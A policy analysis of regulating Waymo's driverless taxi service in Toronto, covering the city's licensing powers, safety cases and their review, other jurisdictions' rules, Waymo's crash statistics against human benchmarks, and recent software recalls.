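The city has limited freedom to attach conditions to Waymo's licence. Disputed applications go to the Toronto Licensing Tribunal, an independent body that can impose conditions for the same reasons it can refuse a licence, such as dishonesty, lawbreaking or danger to the public. Ordinary congestion is not one of those reasons. If council wants to keep driverless cars off King Street at rush hour, it should put the rule in a by-law that applies to every company.

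The city can suspend a licence for up to 14 days without a hearing if the business poses an immediate danger. That would stop paid rides, but Waymo could keep testing if its provincial approval remained in force. The city can also seek fines of up to $100,000 against a company, plus a special fine to remove any profit from breaking the by-law. For a company of Waymo's size, the special fine is probably the greater deterrent.

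A cap on vehicles would control congestion most directly. It would have to limit the number of cars, since a cap on driver licences wouldn't affect a company without drivers. McGrath concedes that the busy-hour cap he suggests for downtown would apply when people most want a ride. A cap could also protect Uber and the taxi companies from competition without removing many cars from the road, if people took a car with a driver instead.

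A charge would be more flexible. The present charge of 43 cents a trip is about 2 per cent of a $20 fare, too little to change anyone's plans. Under the by-law, a trip begins when a passenger gets in, so a car that circles the block empty for an hour incurs no charge. McGrath hopes a charge would discourage empty cars. To do that, the city would need to charge for time or distance driven without a passenger, perhaps at a higher rate downtown.

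The city listed its ride-hailing fees in 2016 as recovering its costs, so Waymo could argue that a charge far above the cost of regulation was a tax the city had no power to impose. The city might reply that the charge was part of a genuine scheme to manage traffic. It might win, but Ontario has blocked a similar idea before. In 2017, under a different government, the province refused to let Toronto put tolls on the Gardiner Expressway and the Don Valley Parkway.

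Curb rules look like the safest tool. The city already decides where vehicles may stop on its streets, and it can send a parking ticket to a car's owner without knowing who parked it. Moving violations are harder to enforce, which is why Curtis asked Ontario to clarify who should be charged when a driverless vehicle is at fault. The city could designate pick-up spots on side streets and ask Waymo to program its cars to use them. Software should follow such a rule more reliably than human drivers do, as long as the map is up to date and delivery vans aren't blocking the spot.

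If Waymo were licensed, the city could also get far better information than it gets from the pilot. Since 2019, ride-hailing companies have had to record pick-up and drop-off locations to within 10 metres and times to the nearest minute. They must also log every collision in Toronto and the number of vehicles available in each area each hour. The city can demand these records for transportation planning as well as enforcement, so it should be able to see how much traffic Waymo adds, though some of the categories again depend on when a driver logs in or accepts a trip.

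Privacy would be harder for the city to regulate. The 2019 amendments let the licensing director set criteria for cameras in ride-hailing vehicles, and the city could try to apply these to the cameras Waymo uses to drive. But council probably had passenger-facing cameras in mind, and a rule that stopped a car from detecting pedestrians could conflict with provincial law. The city could more easily defend a requirement to blur faces in stored images.

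### Should council act before the service starts?

McGrath argues that council should start soon, because technology companies become harder to regulate as they gain users they can mobilise politically. He cites Uber in Toronto and TikTok in the United States. People who rely on Waymo to get home at night would be a much more effective lobby than people who have only joined a waiting list.

The main objection is that council would be regulating a service it hasn't seen. A cap based on guesses about traffic could easily be too low or too high. An early fight might also prompt Ontario to take over all licensing of driverless taxis before the city had gained anything.

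An early start is still better, at least for the less contentious parts. Chapter 546 needs changes whether or not councillors welcome Waymo. Council could set rules on passenger information, wheelchair service and data in 2027, then set a cap or charge once it had some months of Toronto records. Council will also have the most influence while Waymo still needs the amendments. Refusing to make them would effectively veto paid driverless rides, which is the approach most likely to provoke the province.

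### What council has done so far

The City of Toronto still lists no licence category for driverless cars, although a working group from across its divisions has met on automated vehicles since 2018. The city's *AV Tactical Plan*, which council adopted in 2019, asked staff to report back wherever they needed more authority to carry it out.

In the most relevant recent proposal, *Planning for Curbside Management when Autonomous Vehicles Arrive*, Saxe (2026) asked the city's transportation staff to start on a curbside strategy that takes automated vehicles and vehicles-for-hire into account. She wrote that councillors already hear complaints about a lack of loading space and that automated vehicles could make the competition for it worse. The motion, dated 29 July, called for a progress update in 2027 and proposed no cap, charge or licence rule. It is unclear whether council adopted it.

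Waymo's lobbyists have been interested in much more than the curb. Their November 2025 registration, as quoted by blogTO, covers possible by-laws on "operational authorizations, commercial operations, goods delivery operations and ridehail operations". It includes goods delivery even though Waymo has announced only a passenger service for Toronto. The lobbying continued around the October 2026 municipal election, according to *Robotaxi and data centre lobbying set the stage for Council's next term* (Elliott, 2026).

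Toronto's new council doesn't appear to have made any decision on automated vehicles yet. It first met on 18 November, after voters re-elected Mayor Olivia Chow. *Agenda Item History 2027.CC1.2* shows that council adopted an item with amendments at that meeting, but nothing connects the item with Waymo or driverless cars.

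## What is a safety case, and who would judge Waymo's?

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo has developed one for its driverless taxi service. Its own staff write and review it, and its Safety Board decides when the cars are ready. No Ontario rule appears to require Waymo to submit a full safety case, though the Registrar could ask for one.

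### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, recordings or engineering analysis. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. A regulator could receive 10,000 pages of test results and still not know why the company thinks they show that the car is safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly argues that, for automated driving, it is no longer enough to gather the documents that engineering standards call for.

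Other industries adopted safety cases before driverless-car makers did, often after disasters. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's main account of its method, cites the inquiry into the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

The best-known standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL. Under its definition, a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that the system is safe for its intended use and surroundings. The surroundings matter most for Toronto, because evidence that a vehicle is safe in Phoenix doesn't necessarily show that it is safe on Toronto's streets in winter. UL 4600 sets out the topics a company should cover but lets it choose how to structure the argument.

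### An example: the open streetcar door

On many Toronto streets, passengers step off a streetcar directly into a lane of traffic. Ontario's Highway Traffic Act requires a driver coming up behind to stop at least two metres short of the doors and wait until people have boarded or reached the side of the street. (The rule doesn't apply where the city has designated a safety zone for passengers.)

Suppose Waymo claims that its car handles these stops safely in all the conditions it will operate in. That claim is too broad to test directly, so an engineer would break it into smaller ones.

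| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a streetcar that is letting people on or off | Recordings from Toronto, with the share of open doors the system missed by day, at night and in snow |
| It stops at least two metres behind the doors | Logs from supervised tests, and closed-course braking tests on wet and icy rails |
| It waits until everyone is out of the road | Simulations and staged tests with a slow walker, a wheelchair ramp and a child who runs back |
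| It brakes early enough for the driver behind to react | Records of hard braking near streetcars |
| It stays safe if slush covers a sensor | Tests in which engineers block sensors on purpose |

The argument would then have to show that these five sub-claims are enough. A good reviewer would look for a missing one. For example, a streetcar might break down between stops and let its passengers off there. If the driving system relied on a map of official stops to predict where doors would open, it could pass every test in the table and still drive into those passengers.

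The reviewer should also ask how much the road tests can prove. Suppose Waymo's test cars meet 3,000 open-door streetcars and behave correctly every time. A rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure, which here gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 100 taxis that each met 20 open-door streetcars a day would have about two failures a day in total. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 encounters are too few to show that, so a company also needs simulations and closed-course tests, along with evidence that its simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

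### What Waymo means by "safe"

Waymo's safety case is meant to establish the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk here combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. Some risk is allowed, since no car could drive without any. ISO 26262, an international vehicle safety standard, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts".

Waymo can estimate how often its cars will crash, but that estimate doesn't settle how many crashes Torontonians should accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and European Union rules on automated driving share an idea of safety that uses human driving as the baseline. It also finds that the rules are unclear about how to deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

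Favarò and colleagues sort the possible sources of harm into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from how the vehicle is built. Their example is a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service. A stranger might get into a car, for instance.

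Waymo uses several methods to check these hazards, including simulated conflicts and monitoring on the road. For each method, the safety case must address whether the pass standard is reasonable and whether the evidence shows that the system meets it. Staff record the answers in a table that also has columns for limitations and counter-arguments. They must name an alternative approach in the counter-argument column and explain why Waymo rejected it.

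This format is sensible because it makes the authors write down what their evidence doesn't cover. In the streetcar example, they might have to explain why the car checks for open doors when it could never pass a stopped streetcar at all.

Outsiders can't check how well Waymo fills in the table, though. Favarò and colleagues describe their work as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and Waymo doesn't appear to have published the safety case itself. The case also covers only the driverless service, not Waymo's current work in Toronto, which has people at the wheel. The company has published a separate framework for managing fatigue among its test specialists.

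### Twelve checks before a release

Waymo reviews each new version of its driving system before putting it into service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses. Waymo (2025) said no company in the field had published this much detail about its safety processes before.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with them |
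| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it responds when another road user creates a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, crawl or get stranded |
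| Rules of the road | Whether the system follows traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it performs in situations that could badly injure someone |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
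| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and suspend service if necessary |

Waymo can assess collision avoidance by comparing its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. This is a tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or checking a phone. Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real collisions with simulated ones. For example, if a specialist takes over just before a possible crash, engineers can simulate what the car would have done alone. The result is much more informative than the count of disengagements that Ontario collects.

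Impeded progress, meaning delays to other vehicles, deserves particular attention in Toronto because streetcars can't steer around a stopped taxi. A taxi that freezes on the King Street tracks can hold up every streetcar behind it, which is more serious than freezing on a wide road in Phoenix. Waymo sets targets for these delays, and its Toronto targets should account for streetcars.

The main gap in the 2025 paper is its lack of numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum scores. That is reasonable for the whole industry, but Waymo already has internal targets. Because the paper omits them, readers know that Waymo predicts its collision rate but not what rate would stop a launch.

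Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together rather than adding them up into a single score, and a poor result on one criterion seldom determines the decision. Favarò and colleagues note that a single event can still block a release, and that this has happened. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody has a formula for weighing a cybersecurity weakness against a slightly better record near cyclists. But two careful people could therefore reach different decisions from the same results.

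### Who signs off inside Waymo

The specialist in charge of each method writes a report on the new release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and decides whether to release the system.

The Safety Board can also limit a release by excluding certain conditions, such as denser fog, or by introducing the new version gradually. It can cap the number of miles the fleet drives and divide those miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues explain that a system may be approved for rain of a certain intensity, but one city gets more of that rain than another, so the same release carries a different risk in each place.

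In Toronto, the Safety Board might therefore approve driverless cars for a small number of miles in dry weather, then approve them for snow a year later. The public could learn more about Waymo's confidence in its system from these limits than from a general statement that the technology is safe. Ontario requires Waymo to declare its operating conditions, but the province's form has no questions about mileage caps or the reasons for them.

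Waymo has tried to separate the people who write the safety case from those whose work it assesses. The writing team, led by certified safety experts, didn't develop or run the safety methods. Other specialists check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. But all of these people work for Waymo, as do the managers who want to launch.

### What outside auditors checked

Waymo has brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, for three reviews. The first covered Waymo's program for working with police, firefighters and other first responders, as Waymo (2024) reported. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced the other two, which were audits of its safety case program and its remote assistance program.

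For the safety case program, TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process. It read policy documents and interviewed employees to check that they follow the policies. Waymo says the program met the international standard ISO 15026-2 and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Waymo didn't mention UL 4600 in its announcement.

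This is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, and it's more than Ontario requires. But an auditor can confirm that a company follows such a process without judging whether its cars are safe enough. Waymo didn't say in its announcement that TÜV SÜD made that judgment, or that it assessed the evidence for any particular city. Waymo also doesn't appear to have published the full audit reports. By contrast, Gatik, the trucking company already in Ontario's pilot, commissioned an outside audit of its own safety case in 2024 and said it would make the findings public, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024).

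The audit of remote assistance included a visit of several days to watch the staff at work. They give the car information when it encounters a confusing situation, but the driving system stays in control. Favarò and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that Waymo doesn't drive its cars by remote control.

That could matter in Ontario, where a company must be able to stop a driverless car safely from outside the car, unless a trained person rides inside. Waymo may well be able to do this without remote driving, because an employee could tell the car to stop and let it choose where to pull over. But TÜV SÜD compared the program with industry guidance, not Ontario's rules, so Waymo would still have to satisfy the ministry.

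### What governments ask to see

For driverless tests, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation asks Waymo to declare that its technology is safe and effective, and may request a video or demonstration. California, Britain and Pennsylvania take different approaches.

| Place | What the company must provide | Who reviews it | Is it published? | Does paid service need a separate permit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
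| Ontario | Declarations and a plan for work zones and police; more if the Registrar asks | The ministry and the Registrar | Not routinely | The pilot has no permit for it; Toronto has its own licence |
| California | A description of the safety case, plus mileage and incident data | The Department of Motor Vehicles, with outside experts if it wants them | Not automatically; companies can ask to keep parts secret | Yes, from the Public Utilities Commission |
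| Britain | Evidence that the vehicle meets a legal test for self-driving | The national government | Unclear for the company's evidence | Yes, under the scheme for passenger services |
| Pennsylvania | Proof that it meets a list of requirements | The state transportation department | Unclear | Unclear |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the most detailed requirements of the four. Its new rules became final on 28 April 2026 after a year of public comment and revision, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars with a driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. A maker of ordinary-sized cars needs at least 50,000 miles of testing in each testing stage. The law blog Inside Global Tech puts the total before driverless deployment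 at 100,000 miles, or about 160,000 kilometres.

Waymo could cover that distance quickly. Where the cars drive matters more, because the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires testing "throughout the intended operational design domain". If Ontario had the same rule, a company that wanted to carry passengers in snow would probably have to do some of its testing in snow.

The company must also describe its safety case, which has to cover hardware and software faults, the limits of a system that is working as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. If the company later wants to change certain conditions of its permit, it must test for another 25,000 miles and describe an updated safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, even a change in the days of operation can require this.

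California requires companies to describe how the underlying evidence supports their safety case, but doesn't collect all of that evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the material may be "highly technical and voluminous". Companies must also explain which safety standards they used. The DMV chose not to prescribe a single standard because several recognised ones exist.

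The DMV can consult outside experts on a safety case, but it is unclear how it will choose them. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, complained about this in a letter on the draft rules. The complaint is fair, because an expert who works for a competitor or depends on Waymo for income could be biased.

Much of what California receives may also stay secret. In 2022, a court let Waymo keep secret some of the safety information it had given the DMV, according to Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets*. Companies have also sought secrecy at the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger service. Its draft *Resolution L-619* (2023) dealt with companies' "inadequate confidentiality claims" over their permit applications.

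California's DMV and the CPUC have separate roles. After the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo in March 2025, Waymo still had to file a revised passenger safety plan with the CPUC before extending its public service. In an earlier round of rule-making, the DMV defended a ban on charging fees during tests. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the testing rules were for testing the vehicle, not a particular use of it. Ontario's transportation ministry took nearly the opposite view in its abandoned 2021 proposal.

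Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, and it is quite close to Waymo's model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Because the standard isn't numerical, officials still have to decide which drivers to compare the car with, on which roads, and how sure they need to be that it meets the standard.

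Under Britain's passenger permit scheme, the operator of a taxi-like service also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is the mayor's transport agency. Toronto has no comparable power in Ontario's pilot.

Pennsylvania uses a checklist for companies that want to remove the drivers from their cars. A company must show, among other things, that it has a cybersecurity plan and that its cars store data about their operation and recognise and yield to emergency vehicles, according to WHYY's *Self-driving car company Waymo officially expands to Philadelphia*. In late 2025, a state official told WHYY that Pennsylvania had "more stringent requirements" than other states where such cars already ran. No company had yet applied to run fully automated cars there, and he expected some back and forth with the first applicant.

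A checklist is easier than a safety case for a small department to administer, but it is also easier for a company to satisfy without thinking hard about what it leaves out. If the checklist omits streetcars, for example, the company doesn't have to explain what its car does near them.

### Can a company grade its own case?

The main criticism of Waymo's approach is that the company writes the case, sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 2020 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. Favarò and colleagues cite her criticism and say they added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments partly in response.

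They also concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system). A skilled team can write a persuasive case for a mediocre car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds a similar weakness in a popular way of diagramming safety cases. The diagram shows how an argument fits together but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

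The usual reply is that regulators lack the data and staff to do this work themselves, which is largely right. Waymo has the software, the driving logs and the simulators, and a few officials in Toronto couldn't reproduce years of its engineering. California's decision to accept a description of the evidence reflects the same difficulty.

This is a reason for Waymo to write the case, but not for Waymo to have the final say on whether it is good enough. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required offshore oil operators to write their own safety cases and get a regulator's acceptance before operating. A regulator can hire specialists to examine the parts that worry it most, which takes far fewer people than writing the whole case.

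Waymo has accepted part of this. In 2021, it proposed that American regulators begin a phased system by having companies certify their own detailed safety cases. Companies would have judged their own cases at first, but this would still have been more demanding than Ontario's current declaration.

### What Ontario could ask Waymo for

Ontario should be able to see Waymo's safety case without a new law, because the Registrar can already request documents and attach conditions. The form also commits companies to "any additional requirements imposed by the Registrar".

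A request for the entire safety case might produce more paper than the ministry could read. It would do better to start with the parts that bear directly on Toronto:

- the claims and evidence for snow, ice, streetcars and expressways, including the limitations and counter-arguments that Waymo recorded;
- the targets for predicted collisions and for blocking traffic, with the results for the version Waymo wants to use;
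- any limits the Safety Board has set for Toronto on mileage, weather or area, and its reasons;
- TÜV SÜD's full reports, including any weaknesses it found;
- an update whenever new software or a new operating condition changes the argument.

The targets are probably the most valuable item and the one Waymo would be most reluctant to hand over. The ministry could offer to keep them confidential, since Ontario's freedom-of-information law can protect trade secrets. It could also ask Waymo to publish a summary that leaves them out. Transport Canada already encourages companies to publish a version of its voluntary safety assessment, which could be a starting point.

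The Registrar could go further and make driverless approval depend on a review by an independent expert, whom the ministry would choose and Waymo would pay. The power to attach conditions looks broad enough for this, although Waymo might object that the regulation doesn't mention such reviews. Ontario would also need to tell the expert what counts as safe enough, and it hasn't yet chosen a standard. It could reasonably borrow the standard "at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver".

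Ontario could also improve its routine data. California has dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It now collects reports of system failures, hard braking and stranded driverless cars. Reports of system failures and hard braking would be useful while Waymo's specialists are still at the wheel, and the Registrar could add them to the company's conditions now.

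The ministry should ask for the winter evidence soon. The pilot ends in October 2027, so this is the only full winter in which Waymo can test in Toronto under its current approval. If officials wait until Waymo applies to go driverless before saying what evidence they want, Waymo may not have collected it.

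## What does Waymo's safety record show, and does it carry over to Toronto?

Waymo's own researchers and an insurer-funded institute have both found that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the American city streets where they operate. But the figures come from cities with hardly any snow, and they leave out freeways and any dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash. They are therefore good evidence about how the cars would perform on Toronto's city streets in dry weather, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform on the Gardiner Expressway in winter.

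### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its crash record on a safety data page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers in the same places.

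| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The reduction is 93 per cent for crashes that injure pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists.

The serious-injury result is the most striking, but it depends on very few crashes. Judging by Waymo's numbers, its cars were in about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent. For all injury crashes the count is about 183, and the same calculation gives a narrower range of 79 to 85 per cent. Neither range accounts for uncertainty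 in the human benchmark.

Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. With only three crashes in the count, one or two missing reports could noticeably change the result. Still, the figure has been stable. Quartz (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction for the period to March, when Waymo had driven about 50 million fewer miles.

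Calculating Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes for Toronto would require a Toronto benchmark for human drivers, because human crash rates vary widely by city. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but only 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human figures differ.

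Waymo's fairly steady injury rate across five cities is the best argument that its safety record will carry over to Toronto. Even in Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the least, the rate is 0.81, compared with a human benchmark of 6.44. However, none of the five cities has winters like Toronto's.

### How the human benchmark works

A raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even quite minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. Human drivers often settle a minor crash between themselves and never call the police. Waymo builds its benchmark in four steps:

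1. It takes police-reported crashes and total distance driven from state records for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have higher crash rates.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them go unreported.

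Counting the vehicles involved in crashes, rather than the crashes themselves, nearly doubles the human crash rate. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo that also crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than they did.

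The correction for unreported injuries is more debatable, because it is a national estimate and cities differ. If the police record only 68 per cent of injury crashes, removing the correction would reduce the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower than the benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

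Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a useful check because a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers its injury rate without making it a better driver. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police records count crashes. Its figures would leave out a crash between two other drivers, even if they swerved because a Waymo stopped suddenly. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Quartz said the comparison was with people driving "identical routes", which makes the match sound much closer than it is.

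Having a better safety record than the average driver also doesn't show that Waymo meets the "careful and competent" standard in Britain's law and the new UN rule. Waymo says it hasn't published a comparison with such drivers because nobody has good figures for how far unimpaired, attentive people drive, which is a reasonable explanation. The company also uses crash statistics to check its safety case after launch, not to prove that its cars are safe enough.

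### Who else has looked at the record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues at Waymo published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They divided crashes into 11 types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo uses the same methods for its latest figures, but the peer review covered only the earlier data. Other researchers can check the newer numbers because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes.

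*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results also point to fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't come from Waymo's benchmark, though a mix of crash types can't show how often the cars crash.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend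 on anyone calling the police, but the study isn't an independent check because Waymo took part in it.

The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of driverless-car crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than raising the human figures.

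IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers judged only 22 per cent of 736 crashes, across all companies, likely to be police-reportable. The remaining crashes included 89 involving Waymo, 64 of which happened with no driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

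| Comparison with human drivers | IIHS result for Waymo |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix, all police-reportable crashes | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles, all police-reportable crashes | 71% lower |
| San Francisco, all police-reportable crashes | 35% lower |
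| Austin, all police-reportable crashes | 4% higher, from a small sample |

The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own 82 per cent and strongly supports it. The overall result in San Francisco is much less impressive. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain this. That is plausible, since the researchers had to judge each crash from a short description. Their method probably also makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should, because many people don't report crashes that they should.

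Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand won't work as fleets grow. Companies in the United States don't have to disclose how far their vehicles drive, and Waymo was the only one in the study that did. Ontario's ministry, by contrast, collects both crash and distance figures, so it could calculate a crash rate for every participant in the pilot.

### How far would Waymo have to drive to prove it?

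Rare events need a lot of driving to measure. The rule of thumb from the streetcar example works for distance too: if a fleet drives *n* million miles with no serious-injury crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n* per million miles. (At a rate of exactly 3/*n*, the chance of such a clean run would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent.)

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show that it beats this rate, a fleet would have to drive more than 14.3 million miles (23 million kilometres) without such a crash, because 3/*n* must be less than 0.21, where *n* is millions of miles driven. If it had one crash, it would need about 36 million kilometres in total.

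Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for three of its areas, but the same calculation shows that we should treat those three results very differently.

| Area | Driverless miles with no serious-injury crash | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Does this show that Waymo is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | Yes |
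| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | Only just |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | No |

A perfect record in Atlanta is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove much by itself.

In Toronto, 20 test cars each driving 100 kilometres a day would take 31 years to cover 23 million kilometres. A fleet of 100 taxis each driving 200 kilometres a day would take about three years, but they would already be carrying the public during that time. Supervised tests also provide different evidence from driverless trips, because a specialist can take over before a crash.

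Deaths are even rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would need to drive between about 345 and 440 million kilometres without a death, which would take the same 100 taxis around 50 years. This is only a rough guide, since the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. If Toronto's streets have a lower death rate, the distance would be longer.

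Waymo has driven about that far in the United States, but it can't use the simpler calculation for zero deaths because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo evidently didn't cause that crash, but a comparison that ignores fault still includes it. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

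Toronto's tests can't quickly establish the rate of minor crashes either. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company considered 6.1 million miles of supervised driving enough to detect moderate or large differences in its two least severe crash categories. The 20 test cars would need 13 years to drive that far. Ontario would learn more by using the tests to look for particular faults, such as braking too late on ice, than by waiting for a local crash rate.

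### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's cars have also done things that a competent driver would not. The company has recalled its software several times in the past year, which means it reported a safety defect to NHTSA and changed the software each time. Each recall has covered more vehicles than the one before, largely because the fleet has grown.

| Recall report | Defect | Vehicles | Outcome |
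|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for a school bus could move off too early | Nearly 3,000 in NHTSA's later inquiry | Software update; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| June 2026 | Cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive on at speed | 3,871 | Software update from 16 June; more incidents followed |
| November 2026 | Cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep going | 4,488 | Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November |
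| November 2026 | Cars might not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Waymo completed an update on 6 November |

The construction-zone defect should worry Toronto most. The Washington Times (2026) reported one incident in the Phoenix area on 11 April and five more on 19 April, followed by seven cars driving between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cause might be the software failing to recognise a construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

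Waymo began to update the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents afterwards, between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so newer equipment wasn't enough to prevent them.

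Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Wilkins writes that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, but it is unclear whether this was the same event. An incident after 6 November would mean that the latest update had failed too.

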